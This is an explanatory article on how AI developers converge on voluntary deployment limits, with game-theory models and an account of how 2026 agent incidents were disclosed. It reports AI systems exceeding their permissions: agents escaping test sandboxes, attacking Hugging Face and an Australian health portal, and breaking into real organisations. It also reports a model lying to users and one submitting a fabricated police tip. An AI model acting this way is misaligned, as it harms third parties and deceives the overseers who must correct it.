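# Voluntary convergence on shared deployment limits among AI developers

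## What a shared deployment limit is

A shared deployment limit is a rule about releasing or using artificial intelligence (AI) systems that several competing developers apply in substantially the same form, although no law requires them to. For example, a developer might refuse to offer the public a model that can break into computer networks. If its main rivals also withhold that ability on much the same terms, the limit is shared. Convergence is the process by which competitors arrive at a shared limit.

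A developer that keeps such a limit loses time, and usually sales as well, so every developer has a reason to watch what the others do. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. A rival that did not wait could use those weeks to catch up or pull ahead.

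### Developers and deployment

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Because the frontier moves, definitions of it differ. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) used a relative test, defining a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. A company can check a numerical threshold before it starts training, but such thresholds go out of date, so the statute requires a state department to review these definitions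 every year from 2027.

Deployment means putting a model to use, and it takes four main forms. In internal use, the narrowest form, only the developer's staff and perhaps a few outside experts can work with the model. In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen customers or researchers. In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on servers the developer controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model without the developer.

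A developer can update a hosted model or switch it off if something goes wrong, but it cannot take back open weights once they are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) centres its release advice on this point. Developers therefore have to apply any limit on open weights before release.

Internal use is the form of deployment that outsiders know least about. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use their most capable models in-house to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that many companies have no real procedure for deciding on such use. Researchers commonly speak of "internal deployment", but the State of California counts a model as deployed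 only once a third party can use it, and covers internal use under separate duties. Two developers could therefore both promise not to deploy a dangerous model, with one ruling out all use and the other only use by third parties, which would still let it use the model on its own code.

A deployment limit is a rule that a developer will not release a system, or allow certain uses or users, unless stated conditions are met. These conditions distinguish it from a statement of principle. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace in front of executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) quotes one of the document's sentences, which holds that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".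 A company can agree with that and still not know whether it may release a given model.

### Adverse events, near misses and registries

Developers often adopt or tighten a limit because of an adverse event, in which a system causes harm or acts outside its authorised bounds. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the law firm Fladgate, reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. This was an adverse event whether or not it harmed any patients.

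A near miss is an event that could have become an adverse event but did not. Suppose an engineer finds that a supposedly sealed test environment has had an open route to the internet for a week, and that no agent happened to use it. Nobody was harmed and no breach occurred, but a competitor with the same set-up would want to know about the open route.

Legal categories tend to be narrower than these. California's "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that entered a government portal and injured nobody would count only if it met the conditions of that exception, and the open route to the internet would not count.

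A shared registry is a common record to which several organisations report events in the same format and from which they can all learn. Some similar arrangements do only part of this. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and only an anonymised annual summary is shared in return. In November 2026 several governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security and said they would work towards a public repository in a standard format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The planned repository would hold information from risk assessments, which record what a developer thinks might happen, whereas a shared registry records actual incidents and near misses.

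### Five kinds of limit

The best-known kind of limit is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires more safeguards. For example, a developer might test every new model on the steps of making a biological weapon. If the model can guide a beginner through them, the developer withholds it until filters reliably block such help and the weights are more secure. The developer can release the model once these safeguards are in place. A published policy that links abilities to safeguards in this way is called a safety framework.

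Under tiered access, vetted users get capabilities that the developer withholds from the general public. A security company that has proved its identity might use a model to find and exploit flaws in its own software, while an ordinary subscriber making the same request would be refused. Tiered access suits capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, because refusing everyone would also deprive defenders of them.

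A use ban restricts what customers do with a model, regardless of what the model is capable of. For example, a developer might forbid all customers, even vetted ones, from letting its model choose human targets for a weapon. Such bans are easy to write into terms of service but harder to enforce, especially when the model's weights are open and the developer no longer sees what users are doing.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches for problems between steps. This protects people only while the developer keeps control of the model between steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four increasingly powerful sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) compares this with the release of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Stability AI began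 with a hosted version in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

Finally, a developer can commit to pausing work if a specified event occurs, until a stated condition is met. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a commitment of this kind for the whole industry in November 2026. He suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, where lower is better. Developers would commit not to go past an agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone", as Asianet Newsable quotes the proposal in *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. This limit applies to training, but it also limits deployment, because a model has to be trained before it can be deployed.

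A shared deployment limit needs a stated condition for pausing, which a one-off pause does not provide. Anthropic's six-week delay was a decision about one model, and so was OpenAI's announcement on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in internal tests. Rivals can copy such a decision once, but to adopt it as a rule they would need to know what triggers the pause and what ends it.

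### Four routes to the same limit

Imagine three developers that all reserve network-attack abilities for vetted customers. They could have come to this in four ways.

Each of the three developers may have tested its own model, seen the same danger and drawn the same conclusion. Such independent responses to the same facts are convergence only in a weak sense, because no developer's choice depended on another's. Or one developer may have moved first and the others imitated it, perhaps because they trusted its judgement or did not want to look careless beside it. They may also be following an informal norm, which is a rule that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object to breaches. Or the three may have made an explicit agreement, in which each promised the others to keep to the limit.

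While three companies all keep to the same limit, their behaviour does not by itself show how they came to share it. The difference would show in how the others responded if one of them dropped the limit. A developer that acted purely on its own tests would have no new reason to follow, though keeping the limit may now be a greater disadvantage. An imitator may well follow if the company that dropped the limit was the one it had been copying. Under a norm, the others would complain, and if that had no effect they may stop expecting anyone to comply. Under an agreement, they could point to a broken promise and use whatever remedy the agreement provides.

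The delays of autumn 2026 illustrate this difficulty. The Business Times described Anthropic's postponement as echoing recent delays at OpenAI, which suggests imitation. But Fladgate also reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, so Anthropic and OpenAI might each have slowed down independently out of concern over similar accidents. A new norm could also explain the delays, since Amodei had publicly called for slower development in September and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the call. An explicit agreement is the least likely of the four explanations, because Pachocki was still proposing common limits in November.

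It is easier to judge whether developers share a limit when one of them breaches it than when they all comply. For about two years, most of the major developers had voluntarily let government bodies test their models before release or shortly after. Then, in September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. According to Fladgate, criticism came from people who want to make such testing compulsory. Objections from rival developers would have been better evidence of a norm among developers. Without them, the two years of testing may have been just a habit that each company found convenient.

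### Voluntary limits and the law

All four routes differ from compliance with law, where a developer follows a rule because a legislature has imposed it and the state can punish a breach. For instance, the Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies, with a regulator and "significant penalties", according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Piper Alderman. If every developer in Australia then publishes a safety framework, the government will have caused that uniformity.

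In practice the two are often mixed. When California legislators passed Senate Bill 53, they noted that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. It lists ten topics the framework must cover, including thresholds, outside assessment and internal use, but doesn't set the thresholds. A developer may loosen its own thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to verify their claims.

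A single framework can be compulsory in one respect and voluntary in another. Several developers' frameworks have a chapter on internal use, but this shows little about voluntary convergence because California requires one. If the developers all set the same threshold for biological weapons, which the law leaves them free to choose, that would be worth explaining.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

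Developers had made shared promises before any of these laws. In July 2023 seven companies accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and eight more companies followed in September. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to guard unreleased weights, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

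Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same matters took effect. By the definition above, the commitments contained almost no deployment limits, because they required a company to test a major new model but not to withhold it, however bad the results.

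At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers.

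This commitment is a deployment limit, but the signatories share only its form. The UK and Republic of Korea governments let each company set its own thresholds, with input from trusted actors such as its home government. Companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or where it would be used. Two signatories could therefore both keep the commitment while one released a model that the other would have withheld. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

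The main bodies in late 2026 were the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; the government testers in the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute; the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI; and the Trump administration's AI task force. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) reported the plan for the Standards Authority. The task force met the six signatories of the White House Accord in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

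### The steps towards a shared limit

Competitors who want a limit to hold must first estimate whether it can survive competition. They then need to detect adverse events, tell one another about them, and record them where all can consult the record. They may form a norm in response to known harm, but it will be vague until someone writes the limit in terms that different developers can apply. Each developer has to decide what to publish about its own conduct while customers compare it with its rivals. If the developers want to agree openly, they must find a lawful way to do it, then enforce the limit against members who break it and deal with companies that never joined. The last step is to judge whether the convergence is real, including whether the companies that signed commitments in 2023 and 2024 kept them.

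## Estimating whether a limit will survive competition

A developer that expects its rivals to ignore a limit has a reason to drop it first. To judge whether it will, an outsider would want to know how much the developer would gain by releasing while rivals hold back, how much it would lose by holding back while they release, how likely it thinks rivals are to hold back, and how soon they would notice if it cheated. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes how these factors combine.

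### One round between two developers

Suppose two developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to withhold the ability ("limit") or sell it ("release"). The table gives one developer's payoff in points, which stand for everything it cares about, including sales, reputation and safety. The rival faces the same payoffs.

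| | Rival limits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer limits | 3 | 0 |
| Developer releases | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival limits. On average, a developer that limits gets 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p, and one that releases gets 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. Limiting is at least as good as releasing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, so when p is at least one half.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither developer gains by switching alone, whether both keep the limit or both release. Both could therefore want the limit and still release, because each doubts that the other will keep it. Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer describing its own position in these terms, saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The statement is weak evidence of what the developer would do, since one that planned to cheat could say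 the same. An escape clause, by contrast, lets a developer relax a limit that competitors don't follow.

If the payoff for releasing alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because customers will pay a great deal for the ability, the expected payoff from releasing becomes 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. This is always one point more than the expected payoff from limiting. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever it expects the other to do, so both release and get 1, though each would get 3 if both limited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the industry.

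In the assurance game, developers can preserve a limit by convincing one another that they will keep it. This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would still earn 4 by releasing and only 3 by limiting. In that game, a limit can survive only if the payoffs change or the developers face the same choice again.

### Repeated rounds and slow detection

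The two developers face this choice repeatedly, because each keeps bringing out new models. Suppose that both start by limiting, that discovering a release takes k rounds, and that a developer that discovers the other has released will release in every later round. A developer values a point in the next round at δ points today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It is lower for a developer that is impatient or thinks the contest may soon end.

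A developer that keeps the limit gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. If it cheats, it gets 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after, which is worth (4(1 − δ^k) + δ^k)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the limit is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^k, or δ^k ≥ 1/3.

δ must be at least 0.33 if the rival notices after one round, 0.76 if it notices after four, and 0.91 if it notices after twelve. Suppose a round is a month and the developer discounts the future only because the contest might end. The limit then survives a 67% chance each month of the contest ending if the rival notices after one month, but fails once that chance passes about 9% if the rival takes a year to notice.

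Slow detection therefore does the most damage when developers expect the race to be short. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) similarly argues that very rapid progress would weaken the incentive to cooperate by making the race more like a single round. A larger payoff from releasing alone also makes a limit harder to sustain. If releasing alone were worth 6 points, δ^k would have to be at least 3/5, so δ would have to be at least about 0.96 if discovery took twelve rounds.

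A limit on public release should be easier to sustain than a limit on internal use, because rivals can more easily detect violations. They can see a public release on the day it happens, but may take many months to learn that a developer has used a forbidden ability in-house or quietly loosened its vetting of customers. There is a precedent in arms control for limiting what rivals can detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where other states could not detect them from a distance.

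### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The game also has only two players. Suppose that a developer has five rivals, that a release by any one of them would undermine its restraint, and that they decide independently. In the assurance game, limiting makes sense for the developer only if the chance that all five rivals limit is at least one half, so each must be about 87% likely to limit. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that coordinated efforts are doomed if one party doesn't comply, and that Meta would not. That is too strong as a general rule. A company with a weaker model or different customers might take little business from the developers that hold back, who could then ignore it.

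Rivals also differ in strength. The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one player may be ahead of the other. In one of its four outcomes, which resembles the assurance game, both players prefer to pause but each fears that the other will exploit a pause. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not when its supply of chips falls.

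Retaliation is also less reliable in practice. A developer might mistake a harmless update for a breach and release in response, after which both would keep releasing permanently. Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness for this reason. Permanent retaliation also hurts the company that carries it out, so a developer that cheats might hope its rival will relent. If the breach is the publication of open weights, later punishment cannot undo it.

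Finally, the payoffs cover only the developers' interests, so a limit that survives competition may not be worth having. Two companies might profit from withholding a useful product, and their customers would lose out. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is bad for the companies in it but mostly good for their customers.

### Racing to the Precipice

The two-developer game takes the temptation to release as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race might create it. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

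A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team gains by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it does 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting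 safety.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. In the third case, all capabilities are public, and the leader considers only its lead over the second team, Δ. It sets s = Δ/e, the level at which the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when the second team is close behind.

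These are some chances of disaster worked out from their formulas:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With two teams and a maximum capability of 2, the risk rises as the teams learn more. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, as the last row shows.

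The teams in the model learn about capabilities but not about how careful a rival is being, and they make no promises that anyone could check. The result is therefore not an argument against sharing safety information, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The result does raise a difficulty for incident reports, since competitors would also learn how capable an agent was from a detailed account of how it broke into a well-defended system.

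The model's most doubtful assumption is that the race has a definite endpoint. Askell and colleagues call the case for one speculative and suggest that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. A developer that loses one round of such a race can come back in the next, so it has less reason to risk everything to win.

The events of 2026 also fit the model poorly. Developers can examine one another's released AI models, and the leaders are close in capability. These conditions resemble the case in which teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is only slightly ahead, where the leader should take hardly any precautions. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all delayed AI models that year. One likely reason is that a real accident harms the company responsible more than its competitors, whereas in the theoretical model a disaster leaves every team with zero. The delays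 don't show how developers would behave if they believed a decisive prize was within reach.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, identified five factors that would make a developer more willing to invest in safety, expecting others to do the same. They used the same kind of game, with letters instead of numbers for the payoffs. The table applies each factor to the assurance game above, in which a developer adopts the limit if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so.

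| Factor | Example of a change | Chance of rival limiting that is now needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer becomes more confident in its rival | 50%, but its estimate is likelier to reach this |
| Shared upside | Both limiting pays 4, up from 3 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Limiting alone pays 0.5, up from 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Releasing alone pays 1, down from 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both releasing pays 0.5, down from 1 | 33% |

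Ordinary commercial pressures can affect these factors. A developer has less to gain by releasing alone if customers pay less for unsafe products, and less to lose by limiting alone if they pay more for safe ones. Fines and lawsuits also reduce the gain from a careless release. A close race increases that gain, because saving a little time can change who leads. In 2018, OpenAI pledged that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

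Trust and payoffs affect each other. A developer that shows what it is doing may persuade a rival to cooperate, which gives the developer more reason to trust that rival. Suspicion can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues add that people who treat companies as driven only by profit may help make them so.

The paper acknowledges that its analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage for the first company to market, and it cites work arguing that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, developers lose little by waiting, and competition is less of a threat to limits. The paper also acknowledges that it treats all conduct as either cooperation or defection. A developer may misjudge a danger and defect without meaning to, or an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it. The Seoul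 commitments are vague in this way because each signatory sets its own thresholds.

### Can one company slow down alone?

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories believe the world lacks the means to pace that work. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

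In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that with coordination they could do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei sought an antitrust waiver for the second, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he described regulation as the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

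*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a way for a company to influence its competitors by itself, a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done this. In the terms of the game, good recruits raise the payoff for adopting a limit alone. Amodei offers no figures, and he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field.

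Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the premise. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he posted on 15 September that each lab is responsible for training its models at a safe pace and has an incentive to do so. He argued that companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm, and that users will abandon systems that don't act as they intend. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* reports his view that a lab should hold back a model it thinks is unsafe without waiting for competitors to agree. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking rivals to slow down.

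Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument. "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," he said, as quoted in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. He said a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should not release it, and one that feels its development is becoming uncontrollable should pause, fix the problem and continue. He also wanted the United States to develop AI as fast as it could, though Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports him adding that this should not mean releasing unsafe products.

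All three men have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down, and Meta was still catching up with the leaders. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that protects established companies such as Anthropic from newcomers.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma changes if any developer that releases expects to lose L through lawsuits and lost customers. The payoff for releasing is then 4 − L if the rival limits and 1 − L if it doesn't, compared with 3 and 0 for limiting. If L is more than 1, limiting is best whatever the rival does. Zuckerberg and Huang in effect believe that L is that large. The letter's signatories disagree, at least about the pace of research.

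Askell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that L is large enough for the worst dangers. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies avoid a race to the bottom is that regulation and liability, as well as the market, make them bear more of the cost of failure. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that consequences restrain companies, but counts against Huang's claim that AI needs no new laws.

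The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Zuckerberg and Huang mostly mean withholding an unsafe product, while Amodei and the letter's signatories mean slowing the research that leads to more capable models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer that withholds a product can still use it in-house, so it gives up less than one that stops training. Individual restraint should therefore work better for limits on deployment than for limits on training.

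### Evidence that would favour each view

The case for coordination would be stronger if developers that held back alone lost customers or researchers to their rivals and then loosened their limits. Internal records showing that a developer cut short a safety test because of a rival's launch would be even better evidence, since they would show the reason for the decision. The best evidence for Zuckerberg and Huang's position would be a developer that withheld a profitable but dangerous ability for a year or more while competitors sold it. Their position would also be stronger if companies responsible for accidents later paid heavy damages or lost many of their customers.

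The evidence so far is thin. Muse's delay shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. The delay doesn't seem to have kept Meta from catching up, since Forlini reported in October that its models had reached the frontier. But the explanation for the delay comes from Zuckerberg himself. Anthropic also chose on its own to delay in November, although the delay lasted only weeks and the company was already arguing for slower development.

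An incident in July 2026 counts somewhat against relying on each company's incentives. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI already had strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could have been catastrophic. If he is right, a company's losses from one incident may be a poor guide to how much harm the next could do.

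## Detecting an adverse event and telling others

An adverse event can influence a developer's competitors only once they learn of it. For the agent incidents of 2026, this took from a few days to more than seven months, and the developer responsible was not always the first to notice.

### From an event to a competitor's logs

Suppose an agent under test breaks into a hospital's computers. Someone has to notice the break-in, work out whose agent it was, and make the event public. The developer should also tell the hospital and the authorities. Other developers can then search the logs of what their own agents did for anything similar, but each of these steps adds a delay.

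| Delay | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The event happens | Someone notices it |
| Attribution | Someone notices the event | Someone identifies the developer responsible |
| Notice to those affected | The developer learns of its role | It tells the people or organisations affected |
| Notice to authorities | The developer learns of its role | It tells a government body |
| Publication | The developer learns of its role | The public can read an account |
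| Search | Another developer reads that account | It has checked its own logs for similar events |

A developer can give both notices while it prepares a public account, so competitors usually don't learn of an event until it has been detected, attributed and made public. Better monitoring shortens the time to detection, but a developer that already knows what its agent did can choose when to publish.

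### The Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had reached some of its internal data and credentials. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

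Hugging Face, the victim, went public five days after the attack began. The attack was attributed four days later, and OpenAI published its announcement the day after that. Competitors could learn from Hugging Face's announcement that someone's agent had broken into a company. From OpenAI's, they could also learn that the agents belonged to a leading developer and had escaped from a test, which gave them a reason to look for escapes from their own tests.

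Several disclosures followed.

| Date of disclosure | Developer | Subject | Days after OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three incidents in past tests | 9 |
| 5 August | Meta | An incident involving its own AI | 15 |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January | 50 |
| September | Google | A test in May | At least 42 |

Anthropic's first disclosure is the best evidence that one company's report can prompt another to search. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In six of those runs, Claude had compromised the systems of real organisations, three in total. Spot checks would probably have missed these six, since they made up only about one run in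 23,500.

Organisations that might have been victims also looked for signs of agent activity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its sites and found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, including edits (Willison, 2026).

The dates do not prove that OpenAI's announcement caused the disclosures by Meta and Google. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same evaluation company, Irregular, and some of its supposedly sealed test networks were connected to the internet. Irregular could have alerted its clients. Google may have known about its May incident for months before disclosing it. Reporters and officials were also asking questions by then, and any of these pressures could have led a company to publish. No one knows how many developers searched and found nothing, because a developer has little reason to announce that result.

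A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first review missed one from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to real systems during a test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company disclosed it on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened. Irregular published its own account on 14 August but did not say how many of its tests had ended in an attack on a real target.

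Close monitoring can cut detection time to days. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, it found that agents had acted outside the test's limits, with 19 cases in total, all of which occurred between 25 and 28 July. AISI detected the problem on 28 July, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, so none of the 19 cases went unnoticed for more than about three days.

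AISI's 10 runs in 122 are about 8%, compared with about 0.004% in Anthropic's review. These rates cannot be used to compare how dangerous the tests were, because the tests differed and AISI counted any distinct action beyond the test's limits, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. For the same reasons, a competitor could not learn how often its own agents might escape simply by comparing the two figures.

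### Delays of about twelve weeks

OpenAI took far longer to report the breach of the Australian health statistics portal, which includes Medicare data. Its agent entered the portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to find the breach and the time it then took to report it. If OpenAI discovered the breach in June, it waited more than two months to tell the government, but if it discovered the breach in September while reviewing old logs, its monitoring was at fault.

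The Australian government judged the disclosure inadequate. Its review of the incident made 18 recommendations, one of which was to consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour within a fixed time. The government accepted them but, as Piper Alderman points out, has not yet defined a notifiable incident or said how quickly a developer must report one.

On 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia to a police website. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, told the police on 7 October, and published a report on 9 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic also notified the White House. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the 81 days before the police were told passed before Anthropic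 discovered the tip, so a rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by little more than a week.

The tip did no known harm. It went to spam and never reached investigators, and the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Nobody may have noticed the tip sooner because the police never read it and so had no reason to trace it. That meant only Anthropic could have discovered what its model had done.

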